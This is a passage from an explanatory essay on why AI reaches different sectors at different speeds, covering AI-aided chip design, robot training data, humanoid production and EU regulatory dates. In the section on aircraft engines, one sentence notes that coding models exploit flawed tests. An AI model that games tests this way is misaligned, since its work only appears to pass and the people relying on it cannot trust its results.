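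Researchers at New York University developed an earlier and much smaller chip, QTCore-C1, in conversation with GPT-4. That chip was manufactured, and Tom's Hardware reported that it worked on a circuit board, so code from a language model can produce a working chip. Large chips are a much harder test because their parts can interact in far more ways.

### Improving parts of a chip

AI has come closer to products by improving parts of human-designed chips. For example, a person gives Google's AlphaEvolve a starting program and a way to score new versions, and it repeatedly builds on the highest-scoring correct ones, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains.

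Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's own AI chip. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and Google added the change to an upcoming version. The contribution was modest, because Google's ordinary design software independently found the same saving at a later stage of the design process.

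Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used AlphaEvolve to build ArchAgent, which designs rules for choosing what data to discard when a processor's cache, its small, fast memory, is full. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* reports that in two days ArchAgent found a rule that beat the previous best by 5.3 per cent on recorded Google workloads. On an older, heavily studied benchmark, it took 18 days to gain 0.9 per cent. Fast checking doesn't guarantee large gains where people have already found most of the improvements.

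AI can also improve the layout software. *VPR-Evolve* (2026) describes agents that rewrite an open-source layout program to suit a particular FPGA design, then test every rewrite by running the whole program. Across five test designs, the rewrites cut the delay on the slowest path by up to 9.8 per cent and wire length by up to 18.1 per cent. The overall score, which also counted running time, improved by at most 2.7 per cent. These results come from design software and did not require fabricating a chip.

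### The dispute over AlphaChip

AlphaChip is a Google system that arranges the large blocks of a chip. It learns by reinforcement learning, placing blocks one at a time and receiving a score once all are placed. In *Nature* in 2021, Google researchers reported that it produced layouts in less than six hours that were as good as or better than those of human experts. Google DeepMind said in 2024 that the company had used it for three generations of TPUs, so its layouts have been used in real chips as well as in simulation.

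It is less clear whether AlphaChip beats other methods. Commercial software can take hours to measure a layout's real quality, so AlphaChip trains on a proxy that combines wire length with estimates of crowding. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) points out that quality also depends on power delivery and electrical characteristics, among other things. A layout could therefore score well on the proxy and still be poor.

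Critics compared Google's AlphaChip with simulated annealing, a decades-old method that tries random changes and gradually stops accepting ones that make the layout worse. In 2024 the chip-design researcher Igor Markov concluded that AlphaChip lagged behind simulated annealing, human designers and commercial software.

Anna Goldie, Azalia Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, who had worked on AlphaChip, replied the same year in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They argued that the main independent study, published in 2023, hadn't tested the method properly because its researchers hadn't pre-trained the system on other layouts, had used much less computing power than Google and had stopped training too early. They also said the study's test chips were too old to represent modern designs.

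Cheng, Kahng and colleagues responded with a new version of their study, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). It adds more modern test designs, examines Google's guidance on pre-training, uses a stronger version of simulated annealing, and measures the finished layouts with a commercial tool. In their view, nobody has yet confirmed that Google's pre-training method works as described or that the system scales to larger problems.

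Google's use of AlphaChip is good evidence that AlphaChip's layouts are fit for production, but weaker evidence that they are better than the alternatives, because outsiders can't repeat the comparison on Google's own designs. The dispute over AlphaChip has lasted for years even though the field has fast simulators, partly because the important designs are secret.

### What AI contributed to OpenAI's Jalapeño

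The most informative case of AI helping to design an entire advanced chip is Jalapeño, which OpenAI developed with Broadcom to run its AI models. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it on a 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. People remained responsible for the architecture, and AI helped them turn it into circuits and then test and improve those circuits. *Silicon is starting to design silicon* reports a 56 per cent improvement over a human baseline for one multiplier. The gains were smaller for larger units, and the area of the matrix units fell by 10 per cent.

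OpenAI (2026) says the project went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. In Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, says this usually takes 18 months to two years. Some of the difference probably has nothing to do with AI, because Ho's team avoided complex new technologies such as 3D chip stacking. The nine months also leave out earlier work. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hires to tape-out. Without a similar project that didn't use AI, nobody can tell how much time AI saved.

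When the first chips arrived in May 2026, engineers could check new software quickly because each attempt only required running code on an existing chip. OpenAI used its models to improve the code for attention, a calculation central to language models. Performance rose from 0.31 per cent of the chip's theoretical limit to 88.94 per cent in about 40 hours, according to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026).

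Changing the chip itself was slower because it required producing a revised version. Tom's Hardware reports that the revision delivered up to 25 per cent more performance per watt than the original. This unusually large gain suggests that the first design left considerable room for improvement despite the computer checks.

Jalapeño works well as a chip. In August, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reported that it delivered 1.5 to 1.9 times the peak work per watt of the systems it was tested against. The measurements came from real chips, but they reflect the skill of the human architects as well as AI's contribution. OpenAI was still qualifying Jalapeño for production and planned to begin deploying it by the end of the year.

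### Where the fast checks stop

The verification argument applies to digital circuits because engineers can usually state the right output and simulate whether a design produces it. Speed, area and power are also measurable, so an agent can try to improve them. Chip companies had built reliable checking software long before language models existed. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* explains that the agents sold by the three largest design-software companies still depend on these older programs to test their proposals. OpenAI also used standard software for the final checks on Jalapeño because Ho saw no real alternative.

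A chip's physical behaviour is harder to predict than its logic. Chips from the same factory vary slightly, heat up unevenly and wear out. In September 2024, Intel traced instability in processors it had sold since 2022 to a circuit that aged too quickly at high voltage and temperature. A simulation of the logic alone could not have revealed this fault, which became apparent only after customers had used the chips.

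Chip design also has less public data than software. Nvidia trains models on its own designs and engineering documents, which other companies can't use. Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *AI+HW 2035*, call for open datasets. Krishna and colleagues suspect that their agent misunderstood Verilog because language models see so much ordinary software in training. This supports the data-supply view, but VerCore suggests that good checks can make up for some of the missing data, since the agent's first ideas were often poor and it improved them with feedback from the tools.

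Faster design doesn't remove the wait for the factory. Krishna and colleagues expect teams with agents to finish even the most complex designs in three to six months instead of 18 to 36. Suppose a company now spends 24 months on design and ten on fabrication and testing. If design took only five months, the total would fall from 34 months to 15, and fabrication and testing would take up two-thirds of it.

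A shortage of factories can also keep the supply of chips from meeting demand. TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. A better circuit can get more computing out of an existing factory, but a company that needs much more capacity may have to wait years for it.

### Aircraft engines are harder to simulate

Other hardware doesn't have such good simulators. Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* describes agents from Synopsys, a design-software company, for laying out chips and for studying combustion in gas turbines, the type of engine that powers most airliners. Both kinds of agent can propose a change, run a simulation and try again, but simulations predict real-world results less reliably for combustion than for chip layout.

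Burning gas in an engine is turbulent, with swirls ranging from the width of the combustion chamber to a fraction of a millimetre. Computing every swirl would take far too long, so engineers calculate the large ones and approximate the rest. Those approximations can miss problems such as pressure waves that build up and damage the engine. An agent trained only in simulation might find designs that exploit the simulator's errors, just as coding models exploit flawed tests.

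Engine makers therefore have to build and run prototypes. US certification rules also require a 150-hour endurance test and bird-ingestion tests for a new aircraft engine. Better agents could reduce the number of poor designs that reach this stage, but they couldn't replace the tests. AI should therefore reach engines later than chips if the verification argument is right, although both count as hardware. Antennas are closer to chips, because engineers can usually simulate radio waves accurately.

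### How much of this had arrived by late 2026?

In chip design, the arrival date depends heavily on how much of the work AI has to do.

| Level of use | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI tools improve parts of chips in production | Reached by 2024 |
| Language models help design an advanced chip that a factory makes | Reached with Jalapeño |
| An agent designs a complete commercial chip from a short specification, and a factory mass-produces it | No known case |
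| Companies design most new chips this way | Not reached |

The first level is already common. Synopsys and Cadence, another large design-software company, announced in 2023 and 2024 that engineers had completed hundreds of designs with their AI tools. Most of these earlier tools searched for better layouts or settings within a design that people had already specified. Agents that write the logic are newer, and their benefits are hard to compare because vendors measure different things against different baselines.

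None of VerCore, Redwood and Frostbite has reached the third level. An agent can now do most of the engineering for a simple processor, but Krishna and colleagues still consider experienced architects essential for guiding agents on commercial designs. Even if agents soon stopped needing that guidance, some companies might hesitate to spend millions fabricating a design that no engineer fully understood.

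Synopsys plans to make its new agents generally available by the end of 2026, with human engineers still approving the main steps. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 50 customer projects are under way. If a customer finished a design with these agents in December 2026, fabrication and testing would keep the chip off the market until well into 2027.

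## Does the supply of data explain why robots lag?

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons. Nobody has kept a comparable record of how people use their hands, including how tightly they hold a glass, when they feel it start to slip and how they move their fingers to stop it. On the data-supply view, this is the main reason AI can design a simple processor but struggles to load a washing machine.

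### The 100,000-year gap

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data of a large model that handles text and images. Robots need video paired with the motor commands behind each movement, and the largest such dataset reported at the time held about one year of it. Many people and robots, working in parallel, had collected it in a little under a year.

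**100,000 years of data ÷ 1 year of data collected per year = 100,000 years**

Goldberg doesn't expect the wait to be that long. The calculation assumes that collection never speeds up, but it already has. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist announced that it had trained its GEN-0 model on 270,000 hours of data, or about 31 years of continuous recording. In July 2026 the paper *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* described a collection of more than 100,000 hours, or over 11 years. Xiaomi's recordings come from handheld devices, so they aren't quite what Goldberg was counting.

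The calculation also assumes that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot, and nobody knows whether it does. If it does, the obstacle is largely money. If each hour of recording took one hour of work, at a hypothetical wage of $20 an hour, 100,000 years of recordings (about 877 million hours) would cost about $17.5 billion in wages. The robots, breakages and failed recordings would cost extra, but the largest technology companies could afford a project of that size if they expected it to work.

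### Why Brooks thinks video is the wrong data

Rodney Brooks doubts that more of the same data would be enough. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he pointed out that AI learned to recognise speech from signals that engineers already knew how to capture well. Telephone engineers had spent decades working out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has done the same for touch, which people still can't properly record, store or replay.

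Human hands rely heavily on touch. A hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and needed about four times as long. The humanoid makers Figure and Tesla had announced plans to train their robots mainly on video of people working, which does not record touch. Brooks concluded that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away.

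The match experiment only partly supports this conclusion, because the woman eventually lit the match. She could still feel forces in the rest of her hand, but the result suggests losing some touch makes a task slower and less reliable rather than impossible. Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and has met investors who would rather wait for humanoids.

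Some developers have begun to collect the missing data. Google DeepMind trained Gemini Robotics 2.5, its latest model for controlling robots, partly on 5,000 hours of manipulation recordings that included touch data, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026).

### Where robot data comes from

In teleoperation, a person steers a robot through a task, either by using a headset and hand controllers or by moving a second copy of the robot. A computer records video and the position of every joint, and engineers train a model to imitate the movements. They may need hundreds of recordings of a single action that lasts 10 to 30 seconds. The data suit the robot exactly, but each hour of recording occupies both a person and a robot. The operator usually can't feel what the robot is touching and has little control over individual fingers. Brooks quotes a colleague's guess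 that this method is precise to about one to three centimetres, which is enough for folding towels.

People can record much more data by doing the task themselves with a handheld gripper that has a camera. Xiaomi collected its 100,000 hours this way in homes, shops, offices and factories, and an AI model labelled all of them in about two weeks. But a person's arm moves differently from a robot's, so Xiaomi added a second round of training on about 10,000 hours of data, most of it from robots.

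Video of bare hands costs even less to collect. Goldberg estimates that YouTube has about 35,000 years of it, but precise finger movements are very hard to work out from a flat image. Researchers therefore prefer video from head-mounted cameras. Software estimates the position of 21 points on each hand and converts them into joint angles for a robot hand. Collections range from 829 hours with accurate finger tracking from an Apple headset to more than 20,000 hours, as *Not All Actions Are Equal* (2026) reports. The larger collections are noisier, and this kind of video doesn't record force or touch.

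A simulator can run thousands of attempts at once without breaking anything. Goldberg says this works well for robots that fly or walk, and even for backflips, but not for handling objects. Friction depends on microscopic details of a surface, and materials bend slightly when a gripper squeezes them. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Google DeepMind tries to reduce such errors by building each simulation from camera footage of a real scene and combining the simulated attempts with real demonstrations.

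Robots already in commercial use can record data while they work, at little extra cost. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years from machines that sort parcels, and driverless taxis also collect data as they drive. But sorting parcels teaches a robot little about folding shirts, and nobody will deploy a robot until it is useful. Goldberg proposes starting with narrow jobs and combining AI with older engineering methods to make robots reliable enough to sell. The data they collect can then help them learn related jobs, as when Ambi moved from sorting parcels to stacking them.

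### Does more data make robots steadily better?

Three teams tested this in 2026 by training a model on different amounts of data and trying each version on real robots. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used head-camera video, Xiaomi used part of its collection of handheld-gripper data, and *GE-Act 2.0* (AgiBot Research Team, 2026) used recordings of robots.

| Study | Hours of data | Test | Least data | Most data |
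|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 to 20,000 | Five tasks, such as sorting cards and using a syringe, with extra training on each | Average score of 0.30 out of 1 | 0.71 |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | 0 to 20,000 | Four tidying and packing tasks in unfamiliar rooms | 26% success | 75% |
| *GE-Act 2.0* | 300 to 30,000 | 100 tasks with no extra training | 17.1% success | 44.1% |

The percentages can't be compared between studies, because the tasks differ and Zheng and colleagues gave partial credit. Within each study, more data helped, but each further gain required far more data. Xiaomi's first 2,500 hours raised the success rate by 27 percentage points, and the last 10,000 hours raised it by 6.

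Zheng and colleagues found a simple formula for how well their model predicted hand movements in videos it hadn't seen:

**error = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)**

D is the amount of training video in thousands of hours. The paper gives it in hours, but the error would then fall below zero at about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. Each doubling of the data lowers the error by about 0.002, so going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000 but takes ten times as many new hours. The trend has to flatten eventually, because the formula reaches zero error at roughly three million hours, or about 340 years of video, which is far less than Goldberg's 100,000 years.

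AgiBot's model gained 27 percentage points from a hundredfold increase in data. If it kept improving at that rate, it would need about 75 million hours of data, or 8,600 years, to reach 90 per cent. This is a crude extrapolation, and better training methods or more varied data could greatly reduce the figure. Variety seems to matter, since AgiBot's robots did best at the skills the training data covered most fully.

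Some tasks also need much more data than others before they improve. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) found that a robot's handling of fruit improved fairly steadily as its training data grew, while its ability to fold a jumbled pile of clothes depended much more sharply on having a large amount. A forecast extrapolated from the early results for clothes would have been too pessimistic.

Not all of the data has to come from robots. Zheng and colleagues added 50 hours of human recordings and only 4 hours of robot data to their video training. The robot could then fold a shirt with 88 per cent success after one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. When they left out either the video or the matched recordings, it failed. This weakens Goldberg's estimate, which counts only data with robot motor commands. It also challenges Brooks, because the robot learned to use tongs and a syringe after training mostly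 on video without touch. The robot still made many mistakes, and for most tasks it needed 100 teleoperated demonstrations.

Xiaomi also compared its model with π0.5, from the start-up Physical Intelligence. Both received an average of less than ten hours of data for each of four new tasks, including loading laundry and refilling a printer. Xiaomi's model succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts, compared with 40 per cent for π0.5. Xiaomi gives much of the credit to its larger collection of data, but the two models differ in other ways, and Xiaomi ran the comparison itself with only ten attempts per task.

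### Where more data stops helping

More data may not help if a robot lacks the right sensors. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained a simulated arm on tasks such as pushing a square peg into a hole, and found that the number of demonstrations it needed followed this formula:

**log(demonstrations) = m ÷ (P − c) + n**

P is the gap between the peg and the hole, c is the smallest gap the system could ever manage, and m and n are constants that Xu and colleagues fitted to the results. As P gets close to c, the number of demonstrations needed rises steeply. For the peg, c was 2.35 millimetres. On their fitted curves, reaching a 70 per cent success rate takes over a hundred times as many demonstrations with a 4-millimetre gap as with a 10-millimetre one.

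Adding a camera to the robot's wrist or using better demonstrations lowered c, but adding more demonstrations of the same kind did not. The experiments were simulated and didn't test touch sensors, but they support the general form of Brooks's argument. A company could spend years collecting data that lacks what a precise task requires.

### Two tests from November 2026

Google DeepMind announced in November 2026 that humanoids running Gemini Robotics 2.5 had a 96 per cent success rate in a pilot at two Mercedes-Benz factories. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), the robots took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them on trays in the order each car needed. The head of Apptronik, which makes the robots, said that the models improved greatly in a few weeks of extra training and lost very little performance when they moved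 to the factory.

This is good evidence that a humanoid can do one useful job on a working production line. It doesn't show that the same robot could do the other jobs in the factory, or that it works as fast or as cheaply as a person. A success rate of 96 per cent may also be too low. If that rate applies to each bracket, a robot that moves 1,000 a day will make about 40 mistakes that someone has to correct.

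The success rate of the previous version, Gemini Robotics 2, varied widely by task. With five-fingered hands, it unscrewed a light bulb in 92 per cent of attempts but installed one in only 36 per cent, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. With simple two-fingered grippers, it scored between 74 and 90 per cent on three types of task. Google DeepMind reports that the new version succeeds 30 to 100 per cent more often than earlier ones, depending on the task, but even if it doubled the 36 per cent score, it would still fail more than a quarter of the time.

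The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested nine general language models, none made for robots, on a simulated humanoid. Each model wrote code to direct the robot, while separate software kept it balanced. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten household and industrial tasks. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine could steer the robot through a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed five dishes in total. Whenever they got a box onto a shelf, the robot squeezed it between its palms without closing its fingers.

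A simulated test can't show how often the models would succeed with a real robot. It may also underestimate them, since better control software can help a lot. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, Astra stood three bottles upright in five of ten attempts without new control tools and in all ten with them. The typical time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, which is still far too slow for most paid work.

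An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, briefly led a simulated benchmark called RoboDojo, ahead of π0.5 and other specialised models (Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). The specialised models had trained on far more robot data relative to their size and purpose. Astra did best on tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number. It struggled with precise tasks, such as putting tubes in a rack, where the best specialised models did better. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* adds that a few more precision tasks could have changed the ranking. The data-supply view predicts this split between tasks, even though Astra's overall lead looks like a serious problem for it. There is plenty of text about numbers but little data about how a tube behaves in a gripper.

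### Is the problem data or checking?

The time needed to check a result can't be the only reason robots lag. A camera can show within seconds whether a robot has picked up a cup, while a chip designer may wait overnight for a simulation, yet chip design is further ahead.

But Karpathy's version of the verification argument also includes resetting, and someone has to put the cup back after each attempt. Zheng and colleagues' evaluators arranged the objects before each attempt to match a picture of the correct starting position. If an attempt took 20 seconds and resetting took 40, one robot could make 1,440 attempts a day, still many more than the two overnight simulations that fit into a day. However, a chip company can run a thousand simulations at once by renting computers, while a laboratory would need a thousand robots and enough people to reset them to make a thousand grasps at once.

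It also takes much longer to check that a robot is reliable than to check one grasp. Zheng and colleagues usually tested each trained model ten times per task. A robot that fails a quarter of the time has about a 6 per cent chance of succeeding ten times in a row. To be reasonably confident that it fails less than once in a thousand attempts, researchers would need about 3,000 successes in a row, which would take 50 hours at one attempt a minute. They would also have to repeat the test in other places. Fauna Robotics found that its robot could walk on almost every surface but tripped on an unusually rough carpet.

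Walking is a useful test because the rival views predict different outcomes for it. Walking has lagged less than grasping because simulators are accurate enough for robots to practise in. A simple data-supply view predicts that it would lag just as much, since nobody had a huge record of the motor commands that make mechanical legs walk. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that companies made about 81,000 four-legged robots in 2025, largely for inspection, security and surveillance.

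A lack of earlier recordings matters much less where an accurate simulator exists, because the simulator can both check attempts and produce data. A shortage of data does seem to be holding back robot hands, and it is so severe partly because nobody can simulate contact well. This is also consistent with the verification argument, provided that verification includes resetting between attempts and the accuracy of the check, as well as speed.

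### Moravec's paradox

A third explanation is evolutionary. AI researchers noticed decades ago that it was easier to build machines that do formal reasoning than machines that see and move as well as people do. This is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who suggested that older human skills are harder to reproduce because evolution has had longer to improve them.

Ege Erdil's *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024) develops this idea more fully. The human genome is far too small to store the strengths of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, so evolution can't have written most skills directly into the brain. It shaped the brain's structure and the way it learns. For skills that are old and important for survival, such as sight and movement, evolution had the time and the pressure to make this learning very efficient. Language is much newer, so humans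 had less of an advantage over AI, which could also train on far more text than any person could read.

Erdil's account only partly conflicts with the data-supply view. More data can make up for less efficient learning, so the account helps explain why robots need so much of it. But it also leads to a separate prediction that AI should learn a skill sooner if the best people are much better at it than average after the same amount of training, because evolution has probably done less to perfect that skill. Erdil expects AI to automate much of software engineering, mathematical research and novel-writing before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

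A reader objected that movement seems easy only because people forget learning it as infants, and that hardly anyone could play basketball like a professional however long they trained. Erdil presents the evolutionary account as speculative, and other evidence for it is mixed. Walking is much older than skilled tool use, but robots became good at walking first. Recognising animals in photographs also depends on very old abilities, yet AI could do it by the 2010s, helped by an enormous supply of photographs. Evolution may explain why some skills are hard for AI in general, but the availability of data and good simulators seems to be a better guide to which of those skills it learns first.

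### How long would it take to build the robots?

A company can send new software to every customer in a day, but somebody has to build each robot. Denain and Rivière estimate in a report for Epoch AI that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but most of the robots were for research and marketing, so the trend may not last.

If humanoids suddenly became able to do most manual work, manufacturers would first need factories. Building one takes at least six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in the West, though a Western company could convert a car plant in six to ten months. Manufacturers would also run short of reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about three million of one important type a year. A fairly simple humanoid needs six, so existing suppliers could support at most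 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else bought any. A robot with more dexterous hands could need three or more times as many reducers.

Denain and Rivière imagine that demand surges at the end of 2027, when companies are making about 200,000 humanoids a year. They think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Comparisons with wartime production and other surges gave a higher range, 10 to 30 million, but didn't account for specific shortages. None of these figures allows for robots helping to build other robots, which could speed up growth later.

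How many years this adds after readiness depends on the chosen level of use. The table assumes that production grows at a constant rate for three years and then stays flat, and that no robots wear out.

| Humanoids in use | If production reaches 3 million a year | If production reaches 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.9 years | 1.5 years |
| 10 million | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |

The times for one million humanoids are probably too short, because manufacturers would spend much of the first year building factories. Two to five years is therefore a reasonable estimate of the delay from manufacturing alone. Even ten million humanoids would be few compared with the billions of people who do physical work.

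The delay would be shorter if the new software could run on robots that companies already make in large numbers. Manufacturers produce about 570,000 robotic arms a year, and Google DeepMind (2026) says one of its models can adapt to a completely new type of robot with a few hours of data. Since AI also handles simple grippers better than five-fingered hands, capable arms may be common in factories well before many households own a capable humanoid.

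## Do regulatory calendars set the order?

A chip designer can use a new AI tool on the day it goes on sale, but a company that makes AI for reading medical scans usually needs permission before hospitals can use it. On the regulatory-calendar view, such legal differences explain the order in which AI reaches sectors better than differences in checking or data. If that is right, forecasters could learn a lot about arrival dates by reading legislation.

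### Dates, reviews and missing routes

The law can hold a system back in three ways. One is a fixed date on which new rules start. This delay is the easiest to forecast, because governments publish the dates, often years ahead. The European Union (EU) published its Machinery Regulation, which covers robots, in June 2023. It gave manufacturers 42 months to prepare, as Murphy (2026) explains in *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*.

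When a company has to apply for permission, a regulator reviews the evidence. Records of past reviews show how long this usually takes, but a review can take much longer if the regulator asks for more data. Public documents also rarely show when a company will be ready to apply. A forecaster can therefore only estimate a range of dates.

In other cases there is no legal route, because the law reserves the work for people or has no procedure for approving a machine to do it. Legislators or judges must first change the law, and there is no published date for that, only hints from bills, pilot schemes and court cases.

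AI has almost no regulatory route to giving legal advice in the United States. Rules against the "unauthorised practice of law" generally let only licensed lawyers advise clients. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that these rules may keep consumers from using capable AI. The rules also vary by state, and the National Center for State Courts' *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* calls this variation a significant barrier to tools that could help people with everyday legal problems.

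Hardware, robotics and medicine face very different requirements.

| Work | Before use | Main EU law | Main US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | No approval of the design method | None | None |
| Industrial robots | Makers and employers must meet safety rules, usually without prior approval | Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC, then Regulation 2023/1230 from 20 January 2027; Directive 2009/104/EC on work equipment | Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 |
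| Medical devices | Certification or authorisation, except for many low-risk devices | Regulations 2017/745 and 2017/746 | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act |
| Medicines | Authorisation, normally after clinical trials | Directive 2001/83/EC and Regulation 726/2004 | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act |

If the strictness of these rules set the order, AI would reach chip design first, factory robots next and medicine last. Chip design also comes first under the verification argument, so AI's early progress there doesn't favour either explanation. Robotics is a better test, because a wait for approval can't explain why robots still struggle to load a washing machine. The maker of an ordinary factory robot can usually assess the machine's safety itself.

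### The EU moved its own dates

Apart from the few uses it bans, the EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes two ways a system can fall into this class. It can serve a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education or law enforcement. It can also be a product, or a safety component of one, that an EU law listed in Annex I already regulates. Those laws cover products such as medical devices and toys, but neither annex lists chip design.

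When the EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, it gave companies until August 2026 to meet the requirements for Annex III uses and until August 2027 for Annex I products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed both dates.

| Requirements | Earlier date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
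| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | 20 January 2027 |
| Extra requirements for high-risk AI in machinery | 2 August 2027, under the AI Act | 2 August 2028, under the Machinery Regulation |

Negotiators announced a provisional deal on the delay in May 2026, but the amendment only took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. Until then, the law still required companies to comply by 2 August.

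The official reason was that the supporting work wasn't finished. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following agreed technical standards. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies to write these, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard and were still developing the rest. Some national governments were also late in setting up the authorities to enforce the rules.

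When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, its vice-president Henna Virkkunen said it was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. Critics blame lobbying. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, cites an analysis by two campaign groups that found 69 per cent of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 per cent with non-governmental organisations. These figures measure access to officials, not influence on the decision. Whatever part lobbying played, the missing standards were a real problem.

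A date in a law is partly a forecast. Legislators in 2024 expected standards and authorities to be ready by 2026, and they were wrong. Anyone watching the standards bodies could have seen the risk before the Commission proposed a delay. Suppose that in September 2025 a forecaster gave the August 2026 date a 60 per cent chance of holding and a 40 per cent chance of slipping by 16 months. The expected delay would be 0.4 × 16, or 6.4 months, which matches neither outcome, so publishing both outcomes with their probabilities would be more useful.

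The new dates could slip for the same reason, since most of the standards still don't exist. The Commission also has until 2 August 2027 to decide which AI Act duties it can limit for products whose own safety laws already have similar requirements, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. If it decides late, manufacturers will have less time to prepare and more reason to ask for another delay. The Machinery Regulation's start date looks much less likely to slip. A Northern Ireland Assembly paper written after the postponement still gives it as 20 January 2027, now less than seven weeks away.

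### Most of these dates don't grant permission

A company can already sell a medical device that contains AI in the EU, without waiting until August 2028, if the device meets the existing medical rules. The AI Act's dates are when extra requirements begin, so postponing them doesn't delay such devices from reaching the market and may even bring them there sooner.

The EU AI Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when its requirements start, unless their design changes significantly. If a company has sold even one unit of a model before then, later units of the same design also qualify. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they were already on the market.

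A program for screening job applicants that goes on sale in November 2027 can stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely, while an identical one that goes on sale in January 2028 must follow them from its first day. Soares quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, who warned that this gives companies an incentive to launch early, especially with risky systems. The incentive may be weaker than it looks, because companies update AI software often and a large enough update would end the exemption.

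Robots follow a different timetable. Machines that go on the EU market before 20 January 2027 must meet the 2006 Machinery Directive, as Baker McKenzie explains. After that date, they must meet the new regulation, which deals more directly with AI and autonomous mobile machines. It requires an outside body to assess certain safety functions that rely on machine learning and can change their own behaviour. Most ordinary robots will not need this assessment.

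The July amendment also removed machinery from the AI Act's direct high-risk requirements. The Commission must instead add similar requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. According to EUROGIP, this in principle saves a robot maker from a separate assessment under the AI Act. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) reports that medical devices got only a limited way to reduce overlapping duties. Social Europe criticises the change for machinery, arguing that AI increasingly does the work of mechanical safeguards and that workers could be killed if it fails.

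Robot makers face new costs and paperwork under EU law in 2027 and 2028, but they don't need to wait for either date to start selling, so none of this suggests that the law will delay factory robots for years.

### Two arguments that regulation will slow AI

Narayanan and Kapoor make the more careful argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They had earlier compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or make an insurance claim. In most cases, organisations still used simple, decades-old statistical methods. They concluded that the use of AI in such work lags decades behind its invention.

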